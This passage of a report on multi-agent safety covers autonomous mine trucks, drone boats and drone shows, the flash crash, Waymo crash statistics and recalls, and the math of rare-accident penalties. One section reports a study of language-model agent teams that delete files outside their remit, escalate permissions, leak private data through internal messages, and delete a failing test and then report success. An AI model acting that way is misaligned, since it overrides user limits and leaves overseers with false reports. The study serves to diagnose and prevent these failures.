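- In fact, both trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system keeps a safety bubble around such vehicles that autonomous trucks may not enter.
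- Staff deactivated those other vehicles. When the last one went off, the bubble disappeared.
- The trucks went back to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

Every machine here operated according to its rules. The trucks were in a mode that meant they were waiting for a hazard to clear, but the people around them thought they were out of service. According to DMIRS, the contributory causes included staff being able to override critical safety controls and the operators failing to notice the lights that showed the trucks' mode.

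Burgess-Limerick and colleagues group this near miss with the collision in which a person was driving. In October 2018, a worker restarted a stopped truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing autonomous truck. A restarted truck takes some time to begin broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab indicated to the driver that the broadcast had not begun. All the components worked as intended in this case too. These incidents support the MACPO paper's point that actions that are safe separately can be dangerous together, although some of the actions here were people's.

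### Two drone boats off California

In July 2025, during a US Navy test off the California coast, an uncrewed boat stopped unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another uncrewed boat hit it on the starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it that August. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stopped boat, from its appearance, as Saronic's and the other as BlackSea's. In the video, the moving boat approaches at high speed and hits a wave before riding over the other boat's foredeck, then seems to continue on its course.

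The collision differs from the robotaxi cases, in which one machine probably mispredicted what another would do next. Here one boat was drifting, so it would have been correct to predict that it would stay roughly where it was. Either the moving boat did not detect it, or it detected it but did not change course. Reuters cites one person with direct knowledge, who blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon unit that had acquired the technology then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software to control some of the vessels. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software caused the accident, and the company said it stood behind its product.

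The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, so it is unclear whether one system directed both boats or each navigated on its own, and whether any of the software was learned. BlackSea's model can also operate by remote control. An accident a few weeks earlier is a reason not to blame autonomy too quickly. A BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The Maritime Executive attributes this to a person who sent a command by mistake.

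### Drone shows in Melbourne and Orlando

The hundreds of small aircraft in a drone show make almost no decisions. Each drone receives a list of timed waypoints and light colours before the show and follows it without reference to the others. The drones in a 2023 show in Melbourne flew as close as about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so their safety depended on every drone being in the right place at the right time. They hardly count as agents under the definition used so far, and none of their behaviour was learned.

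The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated that show, which ended with 427 of the 500 drones in the harbour. Its final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), finds that the wind exceeded the manufacturer's limit of 15.6 knots shortly after launch and was more than twice that limit in the planned show area. The pilot had measured 12 to 14 knots on the ground and remarked that nobody had tested for gusts at the height of the show. The control computer displayed the wind the drones were experiencing, but the pilot didn't know this, and the software had no wind alarm.

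After the pilot gave the launch command at 18:30:15, the accident took less than three minutes:

- Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, the computer showed 45 with errors, which indicated that they were out of position. Another 78 followed over the next half minute.
- At 18:31:11, the swarm began to move towards the show area, as programmed. Within 30 seconds, more than half the drones had errors.
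- At 18:31:43, the pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position, but had not selected any drones to receive the command. A second attempt five seconds later worked.
- Drones were now colliding and leaving the permitted area. One flew away, and the copilot had to switch off its motors.
- Between 18:32:30 and 18:32:50, the computer lost its connection to almost 400 drones. Some were holding position, some were trying to return, and others were landing where they were, which was over water.

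Collisions probably account for only part of the loss. ATSB attributes the descent of most of the drones to failsafe modes, which take over after a serious fault. A large part of the fleet was made to land on the spot, which is reasonable for one faulty drone over an empty field, but these drones were over a harbour and couldn't float. ATSB also found that the pilot was overloaded and probably under pressure to go ahead. In the last hour, the pilot had dealt with an anxious client and frequent interruptions, and had needed a colleague's help by phone to move the show because a boat's mast was in the way.

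A show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, also with 500 drones, failed because of errors in preparation. *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, from the US accident investigator NTSB, records that the file with the final flight paths was never sent to the drones. The show's position was also rotated by 7 degrees, which put the boundary that the drones were not supposed to cross too close to the audience. After take-off, the drones shifted position and some collided. Many fell, and one hit a child in the face and chest, seriously injuring the child. These findings are preliminary. NTSB's counts of recovered and missing drones add up to about 48, roughly a tenth of the fleet.

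Both operators relied on a plan that prevented collisions as long as every drone followed it. In Melbourne the drones had the right plan but couldn't follow it, while in Orlando they apparently flew without the final version. If the drones had been able to sense and avoid one another, some might have survived the first errors, though a spacing of 1.5 metres in a strong wind may leave little room for avoidance.

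### Trading programs and the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within minutes. This flash crash is the best-documented case of harm from programs that nobody was directing as a group. Staff of the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and of the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and published their main findings that September.

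At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale was going.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long, were among the first buyers. They soon wanted to sell what they had bought, but there were few other buyers, so they passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

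The fund's program based its selling on that volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% rule means selling 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 30,000, the rule means selling 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived. The extra selling pushed the price down, which gave the fast traders more reason to sell, and their trades raised the volume again.

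At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that paused when prices moved too far, so that people could check why. Pausing is a sensible precaution for a single firm, but so many paused together that almost nobody was left to buy. Some shares briefly traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

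The fund had made one equally large sale in the previous year. It used a mixture of human traders and programs that took price and time into account as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the same number took about 20 minutes. The comparison suggests that leaving price and time out of the rule mattered a great deal, although traders were also much more nervous that day. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found this explanation unconvincing.

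The agents here were independent competitors. The fund's program followed a fixed rule chosen by people. The high-frequency traders' code is private, so it is unknown whether learning shaped any of it. But the crash is relevant to the case for constraints because many of the programs already had them. The fast traders kept their holdings within narrow limits, and other firms stopped trading when prices moved too far. These limits protected each firm but made the joint outcome worse. The safeguard that helped applied to the whole market. Designers who want to prevent a joint failure in a multi-agent system may need a limit based on the state of the whole system, because separate limits on each agent's own losses may not be enough.

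### Language-model agents that pass work to one another

Teams of language-model agents, which write code or use other software for people, can fail together without any physical contact between machines. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* that such teams often lose track of safety limits as work moves from one agent to the next, a problem they call constraint drift. Their evidence comes from tests and constructed examples rather than an accident, so it differs in kind from the mine and drone reports.

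In the main example, a user asks a team of agents to fix a login bug and forbids them to delete anything outside the login module. One agent summarises the task for another, and the rule becomes "clean up irrelevant files". The second agent may then delete a file the user wanted to keep, without disobeying any instruction it has seen. In another version, one agent has permission only to inspect the code, but this becomes permission to edit it by the time the task reaches a different agent. The finished patch may still work, and the final message to the user may look fine.

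Li and colleagues cite AgentLeak, a benchmark in which private information often leaked through messages between agents, shared memory and the inputs that agents send to tools. Checking only the final answer misses these leaks. When Li and colleagues replayed AgentLeak data, they also found that filtering the final output could make answers look safe while the internal channels remained exposed.

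In such teams, one agent may hand out tasks, or agents may pass work along a chain. The trained models can lose a rule in a summary without any further learning, but learning can add to the problem. Li and colleagues describe a failure in which agents get better at their task by weakening a rule that the training treats as a soft cost. For example, an agent deletes a failing test and then reports success. A collision penalty that is too small has the same weakness.

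The proposed remedy is to keep each rule outside the conversation, in a signed record that includes where the rule applies and how to check it. Before any critical action, a program compares the action with the current records and blocks it if it breaks a rule. An agent with permission to edit only the login folder could change the file with the bug, but a command to delete a test would fail the check, regardless of the agent's summary of the task. Training would then search for the most useful sequence of actions that stays within the rules, much as in a constrained Markov game.

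Li and colleagues also object that ordinary constrained learning methods usually assume the constraint arrives intact, as a cost or a label, whereas in a team of language-model agents the rule may already have changed before the training signal is computed. Their own guarantee has demanding conditions too, because every critical action must pass through the check and someone must have translated each rule correctly into a test that a program can run. The translation is fairly easy for "do not write outside this folder" and much harder for "do not disclose anything sensitive".

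### How small faults became large losses

These systems had little room for error. When drones fly 1.5 metres apart, a gust that would not matter to a lone aircraft can cause a collision, and each collision puts debris and tumbling drones in the way of the others. Speed made this worse in some cases. The Melbourne pilot needed 93 seconds after the launch command to give the swarm an order that worked, and by then more than half of it was in trouble. In the E-mini market, only an automatic halt could act quickly enough. But accidents did not require high speed, since the truck in British Columbia was moving at little more than a brisk jogging pace.

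Much of the damage from lost communication came from the response to it. The usual fallback is to stop. In practice, whether that is safe depends on what the other machines and people do next, unlike in the aisle example from the background section, where waiting was always safe. Another boat did not avoid the stalled boat. The stopped trucks in Western Australia drew two people over on foot, who were in danger when the trucks started again. Trading firms that stopped buying left sellers without buyers. In Orlando, the pilot decided after the first collisions that pausing the show would be more dangerous for the audience than letting it continue, and the remaining drones finished it and landed safely. An agent that treats stopping as risk-free will therefore sometimes choose badly, and so will a safety filter that defaults to stopping under uncertainty.

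Escalation makes it hard to decide what a cost should count. Counting contacts between machines would give one event for Erith, miss many of the Melbourne drones that came down in failsafe mode, and give zero for the flash crash. Counting machines lost would rank Melbourne far above Orlando, where fewer drones fell but a child was seriously hurt. Designers can give more weight to injuries or fires, but then the cost depends on things the agents may not observe, such as whether a battery will ignite or where the audience is standing. An agent could learn to avoid such harm only if its training included the harm, or at least some warning sign of it.

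## Fleet records: how often machines collide, and errors shared by a whole fleet

The most complete records of whole fleets cover American robotaxis. In these records, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But the records are a poor guide to collisions between driverless cars and to disasters so rare that none has happened yet.

### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required the companies it names to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads. The current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), define a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its steering or braking contributed to someone else's crash. The companies must report a crash if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before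 impact, even if it switched itself off at the last moment.

Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report other crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must still report a crash if their car was the only vehicle involved or if it hit another vehicle or object. A company can therefore leave out a scratch that a human driver made on its waiting car. If two of its own cars scrape each other, it should still have to report the crash, because normally one of them hit the other.

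California's own crash reporting system, which began in 2014, sets no minimum amount of damage for a report. Neither it nor the federal system covers near misses or deadlocks. The federal data also don't give a crash rate on their own, since companies don't have to report their mileage or fleet size, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative of a crash confidential.

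### How many reports involve two automated vehicles

Nobody appears to have published a count of collisions between autonomous vehicles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) came closest in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, because they read the narratives of crashes that companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, since updates and contractors had produced several reports of the same crash. They mention, only as examples, two minor sideswipes between cars from Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. With the Phoenix car park collision and the Waymo report in which one car was parked, that makes at least four federal reports, and all four involve two cars from the same company.

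The true number could be much higher. NHTSA gives reports of the same event a common identifier, but Teoh and colleagues found that it links reports only within a company, not across companies. If a Waymo and a Zoox collided and both companies reported it, the data could show two unrelated incidents. Since June 2025, usually only one of the companies has had to report. The second automated car may then appear only in a phrase in the narrative, which the company can ask to have redacted.

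### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage for a proper comparison. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
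| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first row means about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had just over 1,000. The last row means about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had nearly 60.

The human rates come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

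Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes when it compares its cars with human drivers. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, the same rate as a robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles. By the same logic, a collision between two Waymos should count twice. The published results don't show how often two Waymos collide, because they sort crashes by type, such as front-to-rear or intersection, and not by whether the other vehicle was automated.

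The benchmark is an average over human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a car that beats it may still drive worse than a careful person. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault and doesn't publish who caused them.

Teoh and colleagues used a different method and got a similar result. Three reviewers read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known name. If no two reviewers agreed, all three discussed the case. They found 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles through 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, with no correction for crashes that human drivers failed to report. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven only about half a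 million miles, the rates were almost equal, but Waymo's was based on two crashes.

They also came close to measuring at-fault collisions, judging the Waymo to be the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. In front-to-rear crashes between two vehicles, the Waymo ran into the other vehicle twice and the other vehicle ran into it 13 times. Other drivers still hit Waymos from behind at a 40% lower rate than they hit human drivers, so the 13 crashes don't necessarily mean that the cars brake in ways that surprise people behind them. However, the sample was small enough that the true difference in rates could be zero.

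Both analyses depend on Waymo's own mileage and crash narratives, but insurance claims offer a partial check. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers, according to a study Waymo did with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's large advantage on ordinary crashes therefore seems well supported, at least on the city streets where these cars have driven.

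### What a clean record can rule out

Almost all the crashes counted in these averages are of kinds that happen fairly often. Suppose some kind of disaster has never happened in n miles. If such disasters occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

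The bound for 271.3 million miles is one disaster per 90 million miles. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. Waymo's mileage is enough to rule out a new kind of disaster as common as human drivers' fatal crashes, but not one half as common. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically reliable result.

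A rate of one disaster per 90 million miles matters for a large fleet. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the cars drove about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, such a disaster might happen twice a year, and the record cannot rule this out. Lowering the bound to one per billion miles would take 3 billion miles without such an event, or 15 years at the same pace, though less if the fleet keeps growing.

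Even this bound holds only if future driving resembles past driving. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each release has too few on its own. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's effect so far, but a recent update could have introduced an error that would not show up in the older miles. The clean record on city streets is also weak evidence of safety on freeways.

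The formula also assumes that failures happen independently, which is doubtful when thousands of cars run the same software. If a flaw appears in only one unusual situation, a million miles without that situation provide no evidence about it. The variety of situations the cars have encountered may then matter more than the number of miles.

### Two cars and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

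The pickup's rearmost axle was turned, so it did not follow in line behind the truck as a towed vehicle normally would, and Waymo's software predicted its path incorrectly. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, and that neither car had a rider.

At the time, Waymo had driven roughly 10 million driverless miles, so two such contacts would be a rate of one in 5 million miles. If the contacts had been independent, and all 444 cars in the recall had been driving at 20 miles per hour, the chance of another within five minutes of the first would have been about one in 7,000. The second contact happened because the same pickup was still on the road and the next car to reach it made the same prediction. Two human drivers might also have both misjudged the pickup, but they would not have judged moving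 objects in exactly the same way.

Shared software also made the repair quick. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the contacts and had updated every affected car by 12 January 2024. No comparable procedure exists for human drivers. The fix still came much too late for the second car, which would have needed a warning from the first within minutes. This is an argument for alerting the whole fleet to a failure immediately, whatever objective designers trained the cars on.

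### School buses and stalled fleets

A recall in December 2025 concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software included features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While the car was waiting for a school bus, the software could treat it as blocking the bus and make it drive on, even though the law required it to wait. Every car with that software could make the same mistake.

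When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A fleet can have a low average injury rate and still repeat a dangerous mistake, because a mistake such as illegally passing a school bus adds to the injury count only when someone is hurt.

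Shared behaviour can also stop many of a fleet's cars at around the same time, as happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. In an outage, every car in the affected area encounters dark traffic lights within minutes, so a response that would be harmless from one car, such as stopping until the situation is clear, can block many streets. The independence assumption fails here too, because the number of stalled cars depends on how far the outage spreads.

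### Closed freeways in California

Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives the California DMV's account of later incidents, in which three cars entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

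On 11 November 2026, the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter counts this as the second such halt of the year.

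Waymo filed two more recalls later that month, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and that cars had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. The Machine Record adds that Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault and knew of no collision or injury from it.

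None of these freeway incidents affected the 82% figure, because they caused no reported injuries and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways. But they exposed road workers to fast cars in places that were supposed to be free of traffic. The November recall suggests that the June one had not fixed the whole problem, although the circumstances may have differed, since passing a closure sign on a ramp is a different error from drifting into a closed lane while already on the freeway.

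The public accounts don't show whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove in anyway. A training penalty for entering closed lanes would not have fixed a failure to recognise them. If the cars did recognise the closures, that would suggest a problem with how their goals were weighted.

### What operators disclose about training

Waymo describes its software testing in more detail than its training. It tests each candidate release against acceptance criteria, using several methods that cover the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operation. It also prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. One test method compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger ahead, a higher standard than the average motorist. In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from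 Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

Acceptance criteria work somewhat like constraints. If Waymo applies them strictly, it will reject a release that fails one, even if the rides would be much faster or smoother. The criteria apply to finished versions of the software and need not appear in training. A company could train a policy purely for return, reject the dangerous versions and end up with a safe fleet. Waymo's safety page does not give the thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

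The recall filings give some clues about individual faults but none about the objective. The filing on the towed pickup lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". The description attributes the fault to a wrong prediction, which, as in the 2007 race, is not evidence for either a penalty or a limit. The school bus fault looks more like the trade-off that critics of return-only optimisation worry about, since the car gave up one requirement to satisfy another. But two hand-written rules in the wrong order could have produced the same behaviour.

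Outsiders cannot blame an incident on a return-only objective if they don't know what objective the company used. For the same reason, supporters of collision penalties cannot credit those penalties for Waymo's low injury rate.

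## Theory: why maximising expected return can accept rare disasters

Operators rarely publish their training objectives, but we can work out mathematically what an agent would do if it maximised expected return. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that if the penalty for an accident is too small, the agent does best by risking accidents. It also argues that a penalty large enough to prevent this makes returns vary so widely that the agent needs an enormous number of episodes to learn from them. Later work on safe multi-agent learning, including the MACPO paper, cites this argument.

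### What a rare accident does to the average

Suppose an agent is learning to overtake. With probability p an episode ends in an accident and has a return of −r. Every other episode has a return between −1 and 1, close to 1 for a smooth overtake and lower for staying behind a slow lorry. If the accident-free episodes average m, the expected return is

(1 − p)m − pr.

If the probability of an accident, p, is small, a penalty of r per accident lowers the expected return by about pr. With a penalty of 100 and an accident probability of one in 10,000, the reduction is 0.01, which the agent can make up by completing slightly more overtakes.

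A cautious policy pulls out only when the road is clear for a long way. It never crashes, but its return averages 0.90 because it sometimes gives up and stays in its lane. A reckless policy averages 0.99 when it doesn't crash, but it crashes once in 10,000 tries. With a crash penalty of 100, the reckless policy has the higher expected return, at 0.98. Raising the penalty to 1,000 lowers that to 0.89, which is below the cautious policy's return. The two are equal at a penalty of about 900, which is the gain from recklessness (0.09) divided by the probability of a crash.

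Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the requirement as r ≫ 1/p. For one crash in 10,000, that means a penalty well above 10,000, far more than this example needs. The stricter rule makes sense when the designer doesn't know how much the agent could gain by driving recklessly, since the gain might be as large as the difference between a good episode and a bad one.

One crash in 10,000 overtakes would be far too many for a real car, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a target of one in a billion. To rule out a policy that crashes that rarely for the same gain of 0.09, the penalty must exceed 90 million. A penalty of one million would lower this policy's expected return by only 0.001, although it might look prohibitive in the code.

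Setting a fixed penalty for crashing also doesn't determine the crash rate. At a penalty of 1,000, the agent should accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of crashing whenever it gains more than 0.1 by doing so. How often it crashes then depends on how many such opportunities arise on the road, which the designer may not know.

### Learning from a penalty that almost never appears

Nothing prevents a designer from setting the penalty at 100 million. The difficulty is that the agent doesn't know its expected return and has to estimate it from the episodes it has tried. The number it needs depends on the variance of the return, which equals E[R²] − (E[R])². Accidents alone contribute pr² to E[R²]. Since ordinary returns stay between −1 and 1, the mean cannot be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

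Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

When accidents are rare and the penalty r is large, the variance is about pr², where p is the probability of an accident. Making the penalty ten times as large makes accidents count ten times as much in the average, but multiplies the variance by a hundred.

At one crash in a billion and a penalty of 90 million, the variance is about 8 million and the standard deviation about 2,800. The agent has to detect a difference of 0.09 in this noise. The standard error of an average over n episodes is the standard deviation divided by √n, so it falls to 0.09 only after about a billion episodes. This equals 1/p because the break-even penalty r is 0.09/p, which makes the variance 0.09²/p. A reliable comparison takes many times more episodes.

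Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reach 1/p by counting, because the first accident takes 1/p episodes on average to occur. Until then, the training data are the same whether the accident penalty is enormous or zero.

The effect on training is easiest to see in policy gradient methods, the family that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues analyse. After each episode, the algorithm computes

R · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over the time steps t,

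where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The sum is the direction in which to change the parameters so that the actions just taken become more likely. Multiplying it by the return makes the change larger after a good episode and reverses it after a bad one. Averaged over many episodes, the result points towards a higher expected return.

If the reckless policy crashes in one episode in 10,000 and the penalty is 1,000, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 episodes contain no crash, and their average return is 0.99. A batch with one crash averages about −0.01. These estimates are right on average, but most of them push the policy towards recklessness, and a few push it strongly away. Many training algorithms limit the size of each update, so the rare corrections may not offset the frequent updates towards recklessness.

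A common way to reduce this kind of noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the usual return, so that only the difference counts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that the baseline itself then becomes hard to estimate, for the same reason. Even the best constant baseline would not help much, because the average squared distance from any constant is at least the variance, so pr² remains. Long episodes add to the problem. In their demonstration, cars merge from both sides of a road, and each makes ten decisions a second for about 25 seconds, so the algorithm has to work out which of roughly 250 decisions mattered.

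### Two cars at a junction

In the overtaking example, the other drivers are part of the environment, and a crash has a fixed probability. When the other drivers are also learning agents, crashes can persist even if every agent knows the odds exactly. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Either car could cross safely alone. Either car would therefore pass a test among drivers who always give way.

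A small game shows what maximising return leads to here. Each car chooses whether to go or wait, without knowing the other's choice. These are the payoffs to one car:

| | Other car waits | Other car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1 | −C |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither car can do better by changing only its own policy. One equilibrium is that the first car goes and the second waits, and another is the reverse. Neither involves crashes, but the cars need some way to settle which one applies. Two copies of the same policy in mirror-image positions have no such way, so both must go with the same probability, q. Going is then worth (1 − q) − qC on average, and waiting is worth 0. If going were worth more, both cars would always go, and they would always crash. If it were worth less, both would always wait, and either could gain by going. In equilibrium the two options must be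 worth the same, so

q = 1/(1 + C).

With a crash penalty of C = 9, each car goes a tenth of the time, and they crash in 1% of encounters. Roth's game theory lecture notes, *NETS 412* (2017), use a penalty of 100. Each car then goes with probability 1/101, and crashes fall to about one in 10,000 encounters, but neither car moves in 98% of encounters. Each car's expected return is 0 at any value of C, so a larger penalty replaces crashes with standoffs without making the cars better off.

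A shared reward reduces crashes but does not eliminate them, because neither car has any information about whose turn it is. If each car receives the sum of both payoffs, the best common policy maximises 2q(1 − q) − 2Cq², which gives q = 1/(2(1 + C)). At C = 9, each car goes 5% of the time and they crash in 0.25% of encounters.

A limit on crashes does not solve the problem either. If each car independently goes with probability q, they crash with probability q². Forbidding crashes outright therefore forces q to be 0, so neither car moves.

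| Arrangement | Crash | One car gets through | Nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards, C = 9 | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Separate rewards, C = 100 | 0.01% | 2% | 98% |
| Shared reward, C = 9 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| Crashes forbidden | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Traffic light | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Penalties, shared rewards and limits all raise or lower q in this game, whereas a traffic light changes what the cars know. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Correlated Equilibrium*, describe it as a fair randomising device that signals one agent to go and the other to wait. A car with a green light gains by going, since the other is waiting, and a car with a red light would crash if it went. Neither gains by disobeying, which makes this a correlated equilibrium. Each car averages 0.5, and the arrangement works for any penalty C above zero.

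The table makes standoffs look safer than they are, because the game ends after one decision. Suppose the cars keep the same q and try again after each standoff until at least one of them moves. The chance of a crash is then q/(2 − q), which is about 5% at C = 9 and 0.5% at C = 100, compared with 1% and 0.01% for a single decision. These figures are only illustrative, since cars that expected another try might settle on a different q. But the pattern fits the close calls in the 2007 race, where two cars both stopped at an intersection and then both set off.

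Real junctions usually offer signals that the game leaves out, such as which car arrived first, which has priority under the traffic code, or which is visibly slowing down. Engineers can add better signals. In *Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Planning at V2I-enabled Intersections based on Correlated Equilibrium* (2024), each car sends a central intersection manager its possible paths and its preferences among them. The manager recommends paths with probabilities chosen to minimise the overall chance of collision, provided that no car would gain by ignoring its recommendation. The experiments involved only two and four cars, and the scheme wouldn't cover cars from companies that didn't take part.

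The junction and the overtaking example therefore fail for different reasons. At C = 9, cars at the junction crash once in every hundred encounters, which is often enough for any learning algorithm to detect. Even if the cars learned the crash probability perfectly, they would keep crashing at the same rate. Preventing these crashes requires a convention or a signal, whereas better estimates help with rare accidents like the one in the overtaking example.

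### Harm that falls on others

With separate rewards, each car's reward at the junction includes only its own damage. If it also included the other car's damage, each car's loss from a crash would be 18, each would go with probability 1/19, and the crash rate would fall from 1% to 0.28%. So most of the benefit of a shared reward in this game comes from including the other car's losses.

Some harm may not appear in anyone's reward. Economists call this an externality. Suppose each crash at the junction also injures a pedestrian, and the designers would assign that injury a penalty of 100 if they thought about it. Neither car's return includes this penalty, so they still crash in 1% of encounters. Subtracting 100 from each car's reward when they crash would bring the rate below 0.01%.

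An agent can also cause an accident without being in it. A car cuts into a narrow gap, the driver behind brakes hard, and a third car runs into that driver. The first car has saved time and hit nothing, so a penalty for its own collisions never applies, and more training would make the manoeuvre more common. Gu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a car crosses on a red light and disrupts traffic, creating hazards for others a little later. In their version of the constrained Markov game, each agent's immediate cost depends only on the state and its own action. The harm to others appears in later states, and it counts only if some agent's cost function includes it there.

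Designers can add such harm to the objective. The policy in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) learns to cross an intersection while making other traffic brake as little as possible, and treats avoiding collisions as a constraint. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also included the comfort of the surrounding vehicles in the reward for their merging demonstration. Both approaches require someone to think of the harm and find a way to measure it. Moving collisions from the reward to a separate cost would not have helped with the narrow gap, because a limit on the car's own collisions permits the manoeuvre just as a penalty does.

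### Is accepting some risk a mistake?

Defenders of expected return can reply that an agent with the right penalty does what it should. If a crash is only 100 times as bad as a good overtake is good, the reckless policy is better. If that conclusion is absurd, the penalty is too small. People accept a small risk of death to save time whenever they drive.

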